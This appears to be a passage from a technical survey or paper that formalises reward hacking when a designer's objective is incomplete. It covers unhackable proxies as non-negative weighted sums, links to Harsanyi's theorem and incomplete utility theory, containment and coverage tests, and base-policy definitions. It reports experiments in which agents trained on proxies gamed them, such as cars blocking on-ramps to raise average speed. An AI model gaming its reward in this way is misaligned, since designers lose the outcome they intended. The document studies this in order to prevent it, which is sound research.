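Visit counts cannot vary freely; for example, they always add up to 1/(1 − γ). With |S| situations and |A| actions, they vary in only |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, and the arrows must lie in that smaller space. Skalse and colleagues show that small changes in action probabilities can reach every nearby point in this space. In an open set of policies every action has positive probability, so the agent visits every situation, and dividing the visit counts for each situation by their total recovers the policy. The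 map from policies to visit counts is therefore continuous and one-to-one between spaces of equal dimension, so by a theorem of topology it takes open sets to open sets.

A shorter argument works if the agent may toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies throughout. Two unhackable rewards share a best policy and a worst one. Every other policy π has the same value under R₁ as a mixture that picks the best policy with probability α and the worst otherwise, and the same value under R₂ as a mixture with probability β. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would be better than π under one reward and worse under the other, which unhackability rules out. So α equals β, and π lies at the same point between the worst and best policies under both rewards. This argument does not carry over to policies that choose afresh in each situation. For example, in a hallway,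 tossing a coin once to choose between "always left" and "always right" is very different from tossing it at every step.

The theorem still applies if we consider only the policies that a good learner might produce, because these sets also contain open sets. This is true of the policies whose value is within ε of the best, and of those that choose one action with probability at least δ in every situation, for any δ below 1. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same theorem without using linearity. Its proof compares the directions in which small policy changes raise each value, and assumes only that value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. Either these directions agree everywhere and the two rankings are identical, or some small change raises one value and lowers the other.

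Some infinite policy sets contain no open set and allow exceptions. Suppose the true reward ranks x above y and y above z, while the proxy ranks x above both y and z but ties y with z. If the available policies are x and all mixtures of y and z, there is no reversal. Adding the mixtures of x and z creates one, because z mixed with a little x scores above y on the proxy but is still worse than y under the true reward.

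### Several true rewards that must all agree

Now let the true objective consist of k reward functions R₁, …, Rₖ, and let P be the proxy reward. Assume that the available policies contain an open set and that the true objective strictly ranks at least one pair of them. Then P has no reversal exactly when

P = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0,

up to a constant added to every policy's value.

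One direction is easy. If P is such a sum and a change lowers no true reward, it cannot lower P.

The other direction uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. Either P is a non-negative weighted sum of the Rᵢ, or there is a change d with Rᵢ·d ≥ 0 for every i and P·d < 0. The non-negative weighted sums form a cone. If P lies outside it, a flat surface separates P from the cone, and d is perpendicular to that surface.

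Suppose P is not a weighted sum, and take the change d that the lemma provides. If d raises at least one true reward, the new policy dominates the old one but scores lower on P, which is a reversal. If d leaves all the true rewards unchanged, the true objective ties the two policies, so this is not a reversal. But by the second assumption, some policy dominates another, so there is a change e that lowers no true reward and raises at least one. Adding a small multiple of e to d produces a change that still lowers P and also improves the true objective, which is a reversal.

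The result fails without that assumption. If one true reward is speed and the other is slowness, with R₂ = −R₁, any gain on one is an equal loss on the other. No policy dominates another, so every proxy counts as unhackable, even one that rewards something unrelated. In general, the assumption fails exactly when some weighted sum of the true rewards, with all weights positive, is constant.

With one non-constant true reward, the result reduces to the 2022 theorem. The proxy is P = wR₁, which is constant if w = 0 and otherwise ranks policies exactly as R₁ does. With two rewards that point in different directions, the unhackable proxies range from R₁ alone to R₂ alone, and every ratio of weights gives a different ranking. Any two of these rankings put some pair of policies in opposite orders. Two designers with the same true objective can therefore choose proxies that both pass the lenient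 test, yet train their agents towards opposite policies in that pair.

For the robot with one true reward per room, the non-negative weighted sums are the non-negative room rewards. These are the same proxies that had no reversal among the eight fixed policies. Randomising therefore doesn't change the result here, although it did when the true reward was (1, 1, 1).

The robot is unusual because it has as many true rewards as there are dimensions in which its behaviour can vary. A proxy such as (1, 2, 3) can therefore tolerate small errors, since its numbers remain non-negative. An environment with ten situations and four actions has 30 dimensions. Two true rewards span only a plane in that space, so almost any error in the proxy takes it out of the plane and creates a reversal. The family of unhackable proxies is larger than under a single true reward, but a designer would still be very unlikely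 to choose one by accident.

### Speed and safety

Suppose a designer of a self-driving car cares about speed and safety but has no view on how to trade one against the other. We can describe a policy change by how much it changes the expected speed and safety scores, and a proxy by its weights on the two. If the two rewards are not multiples of each other, small changes in every direction are possible.

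| Change (speed, safety) | True objective | Proxy (0.7, 0.3) | Proxy (1, −0.2) | Proxy (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | better | +1 | +0.8 | +1 |
| (−0.1, −1) | worse | −0.37 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| (0, −1) | worse | −0.3 | +0.2 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | unranked | +0.4 | +1.2 | +1 |

The proxy (0.7, 0.3) passes the lenient test. The proxy (1, −0.2) fails it, because the change (−0.1, −1) makes the car slower and less safe but still raises the proxy by 0.1. If a change that large is not available, a change one hundredth the size is enough to make the proxy fail, since it raises the proxy by 0.001.

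The last row shows what the lenient test allows. Under (0.7, 0.3), a gain of 1 in speed makes up for any safety loss smaller than 7/3. The weights fix an exchange rate that the designer never stated, and the test places no limit on it. The proxy (0.999, 0.001) also passes, though it lets the same gain make up for a safety loss of almost 999. Someone who thinks that such a car has plainly hacked its proxy must believe that the designer has some view about the trade-off, in which case the true objective is more complete than the one the two rewards define. For example, if the designer is sure that one unit of safety is worth at least one unit of speed, the reward (1, 1) can replace speed in the list. The unhackable proxies are then those that weight safety at least as heavily as speed, so (0.7, 0.3) fails.

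The lenient test is more demanding about anything outside the true rewards. Suppose the proxy is 0.7 × speed + 0.3 × safety + 0.01 × honking, and honking can vary independently of the other two. This is not a weighted sum of the true rewards, so there must be a reversal, such as a car that honks much more but is slightly slower and less safe. The damage is limited, though, because if honking ranges from 0 to 1, it can add at most 0.01 to the proxy. A move to a dominated policy can therefore raise the proxy only if 0.7 times the loss in speed plus 0.3 times the loss in safety is below 0.01, which keeps the loss in safety under about 0.033. A yes-or-no test puts this proxy in the same category as (1, −0.2), for which the losses can be as large as the environment allows.

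### Proxies with a weight of zero

The proxy (1, 0) ignores safety but passes the lenient test, because it merely ties policies that differ only in safety. Its position shows how randomising affects the link between dominance and linear extensions.

With finitely many policies, we could take a proxy without reversals, add a small enough multiple of a suitable reward, and get a completion that agreed with the proxy. With infinitely many policies, there may be no small enough multiple. Suppose we complete the objective with the weights (1, 0.01), which give safety very little weight. The change (0.001, −1) raises the proxy (1, 0) by 0.001 but lowers the completed value by 0.009. The same happens for any positive weight on safety, however small, because a loss of safety can come with a small enough gain in speed. So (1, 0) is hackable against every reward function that respects all the strict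 comparisons of the true objective, even though it has no reversal with that objective.

The proxy does agree with another kind of completion, which compares speed first and uses safety only to break ties. This lexicographic ranking respects dominance, but no reward function can express it. So for randomised policies, the proxy needs a positive weight on both speed and safety if the definition requires completions to be reward functions, but zero weights are allowed if it accepts any ranking.

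### What the strict test leaves

Under the strict test, the weights (0.7, 0.3) fail because the change (1, −1) raises the proxy by 0.4 but makes the policy less safe, so the new policy does not dominate the old one. No other choice of weights avoids this problem.

Suppose a non-constant proxy P passes. Then no change that raises P can lower any true reward. But if some true reward Rᵢ were neither constant nor a positive multiple of P, the formula from the 2022 theorem would give a change that raises P and lowers Rᵢ. So every true reward must be constant or a positive multiple of P, and at least one must be non-constant, since otherwise no policy would dominate any other. The non-constant true rewards therefore all rank policies the same way, and constant rewards don't affect the comparison, so any two policies can be compared.

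The strict test allows slightly more proxies when policies are fixed. If a designer ranks x above both y and z, and leaves y and z unranked, a proxy that scores x as 1 and the others as 0 passes. Once the agent can randomise, the same proxy ranks a mixture of y with a little of x above z. But y is worse than z on some true reward, and if the share of x is too small to make up the difference, the mixture does not dominate z.

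For an agent that randomises, the strict test is therefore a very uninformative definition of hacking. Whenever the true objective has a gap, every useful proxy fails the test, whatever the proxy's weights. The test can still be applied to individual steps. A designer could use the weights (0.7, 0.3) to propose changes and accept only those that lower neither speed nor safety, but this means checking each change against the true rewards.

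### The same theorem in economics

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a result of the same form about groups of people. In the version given in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014), society and each person in it rank lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) by expected utility. If society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, its utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, and some weights may be negative. If society also ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, the weights can all be chosen to be non-negative.

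Replacing the people with true rewards and society with the proxy gives the weighted-sum result, except that Harsanyi's condition forbids society to break a tie on which everyone agrees, while a proxy that breaks such a tie does not thereby reverse a true ranking. Assuming that the true objective strictly ranks some pair of policies removes this difference, because a slight shift towards a better policy then turns the broken tie into a reversal.

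Danan and colleagues extend the theorem to people whose own preferences are incomplete, each represented by a set of utility functions. A complete social ranking that respects unanimous preference then takes one utility function from each person's set and adds them with non-negative weights. If two people own the cleaning robot and neither has settled views about the rooms, an acceptable proxy fixes how each person values the rooms and how much weight each person gets. Danan and colleagues also give an example with four outcomes and infinite sets of utility functions, in which the social utility is a limit of such weighted sums but not itself a weighted sum. This cannot happen in the case treated above, where the number of true rewards is finite.

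*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a version for reinforcement learning. It considers rules that combine a policy's values under several rewards into one complete ranking of policies. If any single reward function reproduces that ranking, so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. The weights can be negative, because the rule need not respect dominance. Harsanyi's theorem does not cover this case directly, because it assumes finitely many outcomes and allows every lottery over them. An environment may have infinitely many trajectories, and policies may be able to produce only some of the lotteries over them.

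Skalse and Abate apply the result to four rules:

- ranking by the first reward and breaking ties with the next, and so on
- ranking by the worst of the values
- counting how many values reach a threshold
- maximising one value once another has reached a threshold

Outside degenerate cases, no reward function expresses any of these rules, but some of them still have no reversal with the true objective. One example is the proxy equal to the lower of the speed and safety values. If neither value rises, the lower of the two cannot rise either, so this proxy passes the lenient test without being a weighted sum. The weighted-sum result therefore applies only to proxies that are themselves reward functions. Near any particular policy, though, this proxy does behave like a weighted sum, with all the weight on whichever value is lower.

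### Why several rewards can represent an incomplete objective

So far the true objective has been a list of rewards that must all agree before one policy counts as better than another. A designer with an incomplete ranking might not think of the objective as a list, but the theory of incomplete preferences shows when the two descriptions are equivalent.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of expected utility assumes completeness, meaning that a person can compare any two lotteries. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's own view that this assumption is "very dubious" as an idealisation. It also quotes Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning even as a standard for how people ought to choose.

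Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed what remains without it. Under the other standard axioms, there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q for every u in U.

Manolo (2002) states the two main axioms in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, a draft with nearly the same abstract. Independence requires that if p is at least as good as q, then a coin toss between p and any third lottery r is at least as good as the same coin toss between q and r. Continuity requires that if each lottery in one convergent sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, then the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second. The set of outcomes must also be compact, as any finite set is.

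So if a designer's ranking of randomised policies satisfies these axioms, we can treat it as a list of utilities that must agree without assuming anything more. Independence is the axiom a designer might reject. Suppose one policy has values (1, 0) for speed and safety, another has (0, 1), and the designer cares only about the lower of the two values. The designer then ranks the two policies as equally bad but prefers a coin toss between them, which has expected values (0.5, 0.5). Independence requires the coin toss to be just as bad as either policy, so no set of expected utilities can represent this ranking.

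Different lists of utilities can represent the same preferences. Adding (0.7, 0.3) as a third true reward alongside speed and safety changes no comparison, because it can fall only if speed or safety falls. Manolo proves that two lists represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed cone. This cone contains all non-negative weighted sums of the listed utilities, with constants added and limits included. It is also the largest list that represents the preferences. For a finite list of true rewards, the cone's members are the proxies that pass the lenient test. Anyone who knew every unhackable proxy could therefore reconstruct the objective, including which pairs of policies it leaves unranked.

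A single proxy is not enough for this. Aumann looked for one utility function that gives a higher value to every strictly better lottery and equal values to equally good ones. With finitely many true rewards, any weighted sum of them with all weights positive works, and Manolo proves that such a function exists even when the set is infinite, by adding up a sequence of utilities with rapidly shrinking weights. But we cannot recover the original preferences from this function. When the weights are (0.7, 0.3), a policy's value doesn't show which comparisons the designer made and which come only from the weights.

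### When only outcomes are ranked

A designer may rank outcomes without ranking lotteries over them. Human feedback often takes this form, since people compare two recorded trajectories and are not asked about their probabilities. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) defines dominance between policies for this case.

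The difficulty is that many utility functions fit the same ranking of outcomes. In one of their examples, three trajectories are ranked best, middle and worst. The first policy gives the best and the middle trajectory with probability 0.5 each, and the second gives the best with probability 0.8 and the worst with probability 0.2. Utilities of 4, 2 and 0 fit the ranking and make the second policy better, by 3.2 to 3. Utilities of 4, 2 and −2 also fit the ranking, but make the first policy better, by 3 to 2.8.

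Drago and colleagues therefore compare policies under every utility function compatible with the ranking of trajectories. A policy π strictly dominates π′ if its expected utility is higher under all of these functions, and weakly dominates π′ if its expected utility is never lower. When the ranking is complete, we can test for dominance by listing the trajectories from best to worst and, for each n, adding up the probabilities that each policy gives to the best n. Then π weakly dominates π′ exactly when none of its sums is lower than the matching sum for π′, and strictly dominates it if at least one is also higher. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance.

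To see why the test works, let Cₙ be the difference between the two policies' sums for the best n of N trajectories, and let uₙ be the utility of the nth best. Rearranging the difference in expected utility gives

(u₁ − u₂)C₁ + (u₂ − u₃)C₂ + … + (u_{N−1} − u_N)C_{N−1}.

Every gap between successive utilities is positive, so if no Cₙ is negative, neither is the total. If some Cₙ is negative, the total is negative for a compatible utility function with a huge gap after the nth trajectory and tiny gaps everywhere else.

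Their main example has four trajectories in a complete ranking.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under π | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability under π′ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cumulative sum for π | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Cumulative sum for π′ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |

The policy π is ahead on the first two sums and behind on the third, so neither policy dominates the other. π is more likely than π′ to give one of the two best trajectories, but also twice as likely to give the worst. With utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, π is better by 0.2 in expected utility, but with utilities of 10, 9, 8 and 1, which make the worst trajectory much worse than the rest, π′ is better by 0.4. The ranking of policies is therefore incomplete even though the designer has compared every pair of outcomes.

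The weighted-sum result applies here if we treat each cumulative sum as the value of a true reward that is 1 for the best n trajectories and 0 for the rest. Four trajectories give three such rewards. Up to a constant, the utilities (4, 3, 2, 1) weight them 1, 1 and 1, and (10, 9, 8, 1) weight them 1, 1 and 7. Both pass the lenient test as proxies, although they rank π and π′ in opposite orders. If every lottery over the trajectories is available, a proxy that scores each trajectory passes the lenient test exactly when it never scores a worse trajectory above a better one, so checking pairs of trajectories is enough even though the agent can randomise. With three or more trajectories, every non-constant proxy fails the strict test, because the cumulative sums do not all rank policies alike.

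A score for each whole trajectory may be impossible to split into rewards for individual actions. Drago and colleagues handle this by choosing utilities and rewards together. They set the best trajectory's utility to 1 and the worst's to 0, keep a minimum gap between the utilities of neighbours in the ranking, and minimise the squared error between the utilities and the total rewards. If the error is zero, the rewards reproduce the ranking exactly. Otherwise the rewards may misrank some trajectories, and they bound the resulting loss with an index that compares the two sets of optimal policies.

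If the ranking of trajectories is itself incomplete, the definition stays the same. Drago and colleagues prove that π then weakly dominates π′ exactly when it passes the cumulative-sum test for every linear extension of the ranking. These linear extensions complete the ranking of outcomes, whereas the first candidate definition applied linear extensions to policies. Checking them all can take very long, since N trajectories can have as many as N! linear extensions.

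Checking a few extensions that together determine the partial order is not enough to prove dominance. Suppose the robot's outcome is the set of rooms it cleans, and outcomes are ranked only by the rule that adding a room is better. The room values (4, 2, 1), (1, 4, 2) and (2, 1, 4) give three extensions whose shared comparisons are exactly this order. One policy cleans the whole house with probability 0.4 and otherwise cleans a single room at random. A second policy cleans two rooms at random with probability 0.6 and otherwise cleans nothing. The first policy passes the cumulative-sum test against the second for all three extensions. But it cleans at least two rooms with probability only 0.4, against 0.6 for the second, so it fails the test for an extension that ranks every pair of rooms above every single room, and neither policy dominates the other.

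The result changes when there is one true reward per room. The first policy cleans each room with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, so the first dominates. But a proxy that gives a reward of 1 whenever at least two rooms are clean ranks the second policy higher. This is a reversal if the designer cares about each room's expected cleanliness, but not if the designer has only ranked outcomes, because the proxy never scores a better outcome below a worse one. These two objectives agree on every pair of fixed policies, so a designer has to consider policies that randomise to tell them apart or to tell whether the proxy is hackable.

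## Constructed cases: comparing sets of maximal policies

The third candidate definition concerns only the policies where optimisation ends, which are those that score highest on the proxy. It depends on whether these policies are maximal by the true objective, meaning that no available policy dominates them.

If the cleaning robot's battery lasts for at most two rooms, it can no longer clean the whole house, which leaves seven policies. The rule that adding a room is better ranks 12 pairs of these policies. The maximal policies are {A,B}, {A,K} and {B,K}.

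### Maximal and best

"Optimal" can mean two things when a ranking is incomplete. An option is best if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option is better. Every maximal option is also best when the ranking is complete, but in an incomplete ranking an option can be maximal just because it isn't ranked against the others. None of the robot's three pairs of rooms is best, because none is at least as good as the other two.

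This distinction is central to the economist Amartya Sen's account of rational choice, in which he argued that a maximal option is enough. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging their options. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) replies that being maximal does not justify a choice. Its main example is Sophie's Choice, in which a Nazi guard tells a mother that only one of her two children will live and that she must pick which. Neither option seems worse, so both are maximal, yet it is hard to accept that either choice is justified. Similarly, if the robot's policy is maximal, no available policy would have been better, but the result may still be unacceptable.

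Papers on reinforcement learning use "optimal" in both senses. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, require an optimal policy to be at least as good as every other policy from every point the agent could reach. They show that such policies can exist even when no reward function expresses the goal. In one of their examples, any policy with some chance of an unacceptable event ranks below every policy with none. That ranking is complete, however. The two-room robot has no optimal policy under their definition. Drago and colleagues, who allow gaps in the ranking, call a policy optimal if no other policy strictly dominates it, so all three pairs are optimal under theirs.

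### The containment and coverage tests

A policy is proxy-optimal if no available policy scores higher on the proxy. A proxy passes the containment test if every proxy-optimal policy is maximal under the true objective. It passes the coverage test if every maximal policy has the same true values as some proxy-optimal policy. The table shows whether each proxy passes these tests for the two-room robot and how many ranked pairs it reverses.

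| Proxy | Proxy-optimal policies | Containment | Coverage | Reversals (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | {A,B}, {A,K}, {B,K} | pass | pass | 0 |
| (3, 2, 1) | {A,B} | pass | fail | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | {A}, {A,B}, {A,K} | fail | fail | 0 |
| (3, 1, −2) | {A,B} | pass | fail | 4 |
| (0, 0, 0) | all seven | fail | pass | 0 |

Containment is closer than coverage to the ordinary idea of hacking. If a proxy fails containment, an agent could optimise it perfectly and still end up with a policy that the designer would certainly want to replace. Failing coverage does no harm when the robot will follow only one policy. It matters if someone will later choose among the policies that optimisation produces. For example, a household that wants the bedroom and kitchen cleaned will not find that option under (3, 2, 1).

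The constant proxy (0, 0, 0) was the only room reward that no linear extension could contradict. It fails containment here because it gives cleaning nothing the same value as every other result.

Sen showed that we can always redescribe choosing a maximal option as choosing a best one if we treat unranked maximal options as equally good. For a finite list of policies, a proxy that scores 1 for every maximal policy and 0 for the rest therefore passes both tests. But its scores must change with the list, because a fixed proxy that tied every unranked pair would also tie pairs that the objective ranks, such as {B} and {B,K}.

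### Measuring the loss

The index that Drago and colleagues use to bound the loss from approximating utilities by ordinary rewards measures how far apart two sets of maximal policies are. Let u be the designer's list of utilities and û the approximation. The loss in moving from a policy π to a policy π̂ is

loss(π → π̂) = Σⱼ max(0, Jⱼ(π) − Jⱼ(π̂)),

where Jⱼ is the expected value of the jth utility. Gains on one utility do not cancel losses on another. The index is the larger of two numbers:

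- For each policy that is maximal under u, find the smallest loss, measured in u, in moving to a policy that is maximal under û. Take the largest of these losses.
- For each policy that is maximal under û, find the smallest loss, measured in û, in moving to a policy that is maximal under u. Take the largest of these losses.

Let u be the three single-room rewards and û the proxy (1, 0, 0). The first number is 1, a failure of coverage, because moving from {B,K} to {A,B} loses the kitchen and no proxy-optimal policy is closer. The second number is 0, because moving from {A} to {A,B} loses nothing on the proxy and the calculation never uses the true rewards to compare the two policies. The index therefore includes no loss for ending at the dominated policy {A}.

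A measure of containment must use the true rewards in both directions. For each proxy-optimal policy, we find the maximal policy that exceeds it by the smallest total amount on the true rewards. {A,B} exceeds {A} by 1, so the proxy has a containment loss of 1. With finitely many policies, this loss is zero exactly when the proxy passes the containment test.

Drago and colleagues prove that the index is at most 2√(mη), where m is the number of utilities and η is the squared difference between u and û, summed over all trajectories and utilities. The bound can be loose. If û keeps the attic's reward and sets the other two to zero, it differs from u by 1 on the bedroom in three policies and by 1 on the kitchen in three, so η = 6. The bound is then 2√18, about 8.5, while the index is still 1.

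### Positive weights and zero weights

A proxy that gives a positive weight to every true reward always passes containment. Suppose some policy π′ dominates a proxy-optimal policy π. Then π′ is at least as good on every true reward and better on at least one. Because all the weights are positive, π′ also scores higher on the proxy, which contradicts π's optimality.

The argument fails if a weight is zero, because π′ may be better only on the reward that the proxy ignores. This is why {A} and {A,B} have the same score under (1, 0, 0). But for a finite list of policies, a proxy without reversals always has at least one proxy-optimal policy that is maximal. Any policy that dominates a top scorer must also be a top scorer, and repeatedly moving to a dominating policy eventually leads to a maximal one. If only one policy scores highest, it is therefore maximal even when some weights are zero.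 A non-maximal policy can be proxy-optimal only if it ties with a policy that dominates it, and a small positive weight on each neglected reward removes such ties.

Some maximal policies do not have the highest weighted sum for any choice of positive weights. Suppose a car has three fixed policies, with speed and safety values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). All three are maximal, but for any weights that sum to one, the third scores 0.4 and one of the others scores at least 0.5, so no weighted sum selects the third. If the car can toss a coin to choose between the first two, its expected values are (0.5, 0.5), which dominate the third policy's. When an agent can randomise freely among finitely many actions in finitely many situations, every policy that is still maximal scores highest for some positive weights.

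The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that judges options by such weightings instead of by dominance. As *Optimization and Beyond* describes it, a person has several acceptable ways of scoring options, every mixture of them is also acceptable, and an option is admissible if it scores highest on at least one. The policy (0.4, 0.4) is maximal but not admissible. If each room's reward is an acceptable score, {A} is admissible for the two-room robot because it ties for the highest attic reward, but it is not maximal. A definition of hacking based on Levi's rule would therefore count some cases as hacking that the containment test does not, and vice versa.

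### When no policy is maximal

Every finite list of policies has a maximal one if the true objective contains no cycles, which is true of any partial order. Cycles can arise when an objective comes from a vote. Suppose three people own the robot, value the rooms at (4, 2, 1), (1, 4, 2) and (2, 1, 4), and rank policies by majority. Different majorities prefer {A} to {B}, {B} to {K}, and {K} to {A}. If the battery lasts for only one room, then for every policy there is another that a majority prefers, so none is maximal. *Optimization and Beyond* proposes treating the options in such a cycle as equally good and picking any of them.

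An infinite set of policies may have no maximal member even without cycles. If the robot can clean each room with any probability strictly between 0 and 1, it can always improve a policy by raising one of the probabilities slightly. Many learning systems have such policies, because they give every action a positive probability. Unless the proxy is constant, no policy in such a set is proxy-optimal either. Even (1, −1, 0), which penalises a clean bedroom, therefore passes the containment test, because it has no optimal policies that could fail it.

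Including the limiting policies ensures that a maximal policy exists. With finitely many situations and actions, the set of all policies contains its limits, and value changes continuously with the action probabilities. A positively weighted sum of the true rewards therefore has a highest value, and any policy that attains it is maximal.

### Disagreements with the reversal test

The proxy (1, 0, 0) has no reversal but fails containment, because it doesn't reward the robot for using the second half of its battery. The proxy (3, 1, −2) satisfies containment but has reversals. Its highest score is 4, for {A,B}, which is maximal. But it scores cleaning the kitchen at −2 and cleaning nothing at 0, and it also ranks {B,K} below cleaning nothing, {A,K} below {A}, and {B,K} below {B}.

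Removing policies from a list cannot introduce a reversal, but it can make a proxy that passed containment fail. Locking the attic and the bedroom leaves the robot with two policies, cleaning the kitchen and cleaning nothing, and under (3, 1, −2) it would clean nothing. Adding policies can also make a proxy fail containment. With a full battery, the robot could clean the whole house, but that scores 2 on this proxy and {A,B} scores 4, so it would choose {A,B}, which is no longer maximal.

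A designer who doesn't know which policies will be available may want a proxy that passes containment for every possible list. It is enough to check lists of two policies. If one policy dominates the other, it must be the only top scorer. The proxy must therefore score every policy strictly above those it dominates, which is stricter than the reversal test because it rules out ties as well as reversals. The proxy (3, 2, 1) meets this requirement, while (1, 0, 0) and (3, 1, −2) do not.

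### Policies that training reaches

Containment concerns the proxy's optimum, and training often stops before reaching it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that corrects a handwritten proxy by collecting preferences between trajectories of the trained policy and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The researchers note that they cannot guarantee finding an optimal policy for the corrected reward. When they trained new policies on that reward in a simulation of insulin treatment, the policies performed nearly optimally after the usual number of training steps but deteriorated after substantially more. A test of the optimum alone could have rejected a reward that worked well for the planned amount of training.

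However, a reversal far from any optimum may never affect the agent. Suppose the robot learns by changing one room at a time and keeps any change that raises its score under (3, 1, −2). If it starts by cleaning nothing and makes the most rewarding change first, it adds the attic and then the bedroom, and neither change is for the worse.

If training starts from {A,K} instead, the robot doesn't have enough battery to add the bedroom, so the only single change that raises the score is to drop the kitchen. The robot must therefore pass through {A}, which is worse than {A,K}, before it can reach {A,B}. If training stops at {A}, the household is left without a clean kitchen or a clean bedroom. The proxy passes containment in both cases, and whether its reversals matter depends on where training starts and when it stops.

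For policies close to the optimum, we can bound the possible loss as we did for the car whose proxy also rewarded honking. Suppose the proxy is a weighted sum of true rewards with positive weights wᵢ, and training reaches a policy that scores within ε of the highest proxy value. A policy that dominates it can then be better by at most ε/wᵢ on the ith true reward. With ε = 0.01 and a weight of 0.001 on safety, the avoidable loss of safety could be as large as 10. Positive weights guarantee that a policy at the exact optimum is maximal, but if one weight is tiny, a policy just short of the optimum can still have a large avoidable loss on that reward.

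### Comparing the result with a starting policy

A definition can instead compare the trained policy with one that the designer already has. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, do this with a definition in two parts. The first sets a minimum standard for calling something a proxy. For the situations and actions that a base policy visits, the proxy reward R̃ must have a positive correlation with the true reward R:

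r = E[(R̃ − J(R̃)) (R − J(R))] / (σ_R̃ σ_R) > 0.

The average E weights each situation and action by how often the base policy visits it. J(R̃) and J(R) are the average rewards of the base policy, and σ_R̃ and σ_R are the standard deviations of those rewards. This condition excludes a reward such as −R, which leads to bad results but would never have been taken for a proxy.

Under the second part, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true value than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this is true of at least one of its optimal policies. A policy that falls short of the best achievable true value doesn't count as reward hacking unless it is also worse than the base policy.

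Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. One is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars merge with human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. Under a base policy that imitates human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained on the proxy blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed quickly while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs.

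| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on it gave a worse result than the base policy. The evidence is weakest for the language model, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on that larger model because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too. In the gridworld, training on the true reward did not find the best policy. It reached a true reward of 8.54, while training on the proxy with a penalty for departing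 from the base policy's visit counts reached 9.17.

The correlation condition places no limit on rewards where the base policy never goes. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy, and calculate the worst one for a new policy. If the new policy enters situations that the base policy never visits, the worst case is arbitrarily bad. Otherwise, the gain in true reward over the base policy is at least

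r·p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²).

Here p is the gain in proxy reward, and χ² measures how far the visit counts have moved from those of the base policy. Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. With r = 0.6 and p = 1, the bound is about 0.03 when χ² = 1.5, which rules out hacking. When χ² = 2, the bound is −0.2, so hacking is possible.

Marklund and colleagues object that the designer can choose any base policy. If the base policy is very good, a policy can be worse than it and still be useful. They add that a single threshold does not measure how bad a policy is, so a policy barely worse than the base policy is classified the same as a disastrous one. They prefer to start from the value that results if nobody deploys the agent, which does not depend on the designer's choice of policy.

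*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses a starting policy without the correlation condition. It applies the 2022 definition to just two policies, the proxy-optimal policy and the starting policy. The proxy-optimal policy cannot score lower on the proxy, so the only possible reversal is that it scores higher and has a lower true value. This matches the second part of the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues except when the proxy scores tie. If the robot starts at {A,B} and the proxy (1, 0, 0) leads it to {A}, the true result is worse but the proxy scores are equal. There is no reversal under the two-policy version, but this is still hacking under the rule that counts any fall in true value below the starting policy's.

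The paper proves that its repaired reward is unhackable in this limited sense once the trained policy stops changing. The proof assumes that training finds the optimum and that people compare every trajectory of one policy with every trajectory of the other without error. The guarantee is only as strong as the reference policy. In further experiments, a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well for repairing the proxy, but a guarantee of being no worse than a random policy is very weak.

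### Starting policies when the objective is incomplete

Under a partial order, "worse than the start" still clearly means that the starting policy dominates the final one. But the final policy can now also be incomparable with the start, instead of better, worse or equally good. If the robot starts at {A,K} and optimizing the proxy (3, 1, −2) takes it to {A,B}, it has exchanged a clean kitchen for a clean bedroom, and the objective does not rank the two policies.

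Reporting "incomparable" as a separate verdict, with the change in each reward where numbers exist, avoids two problems. It would be too strict to call every incomparable result a hack, since (3, 2, 1) leads to the same exchange while respecting all the true comparisons. Calling them all safe would hide a possibly large loss on one of the true rewards.

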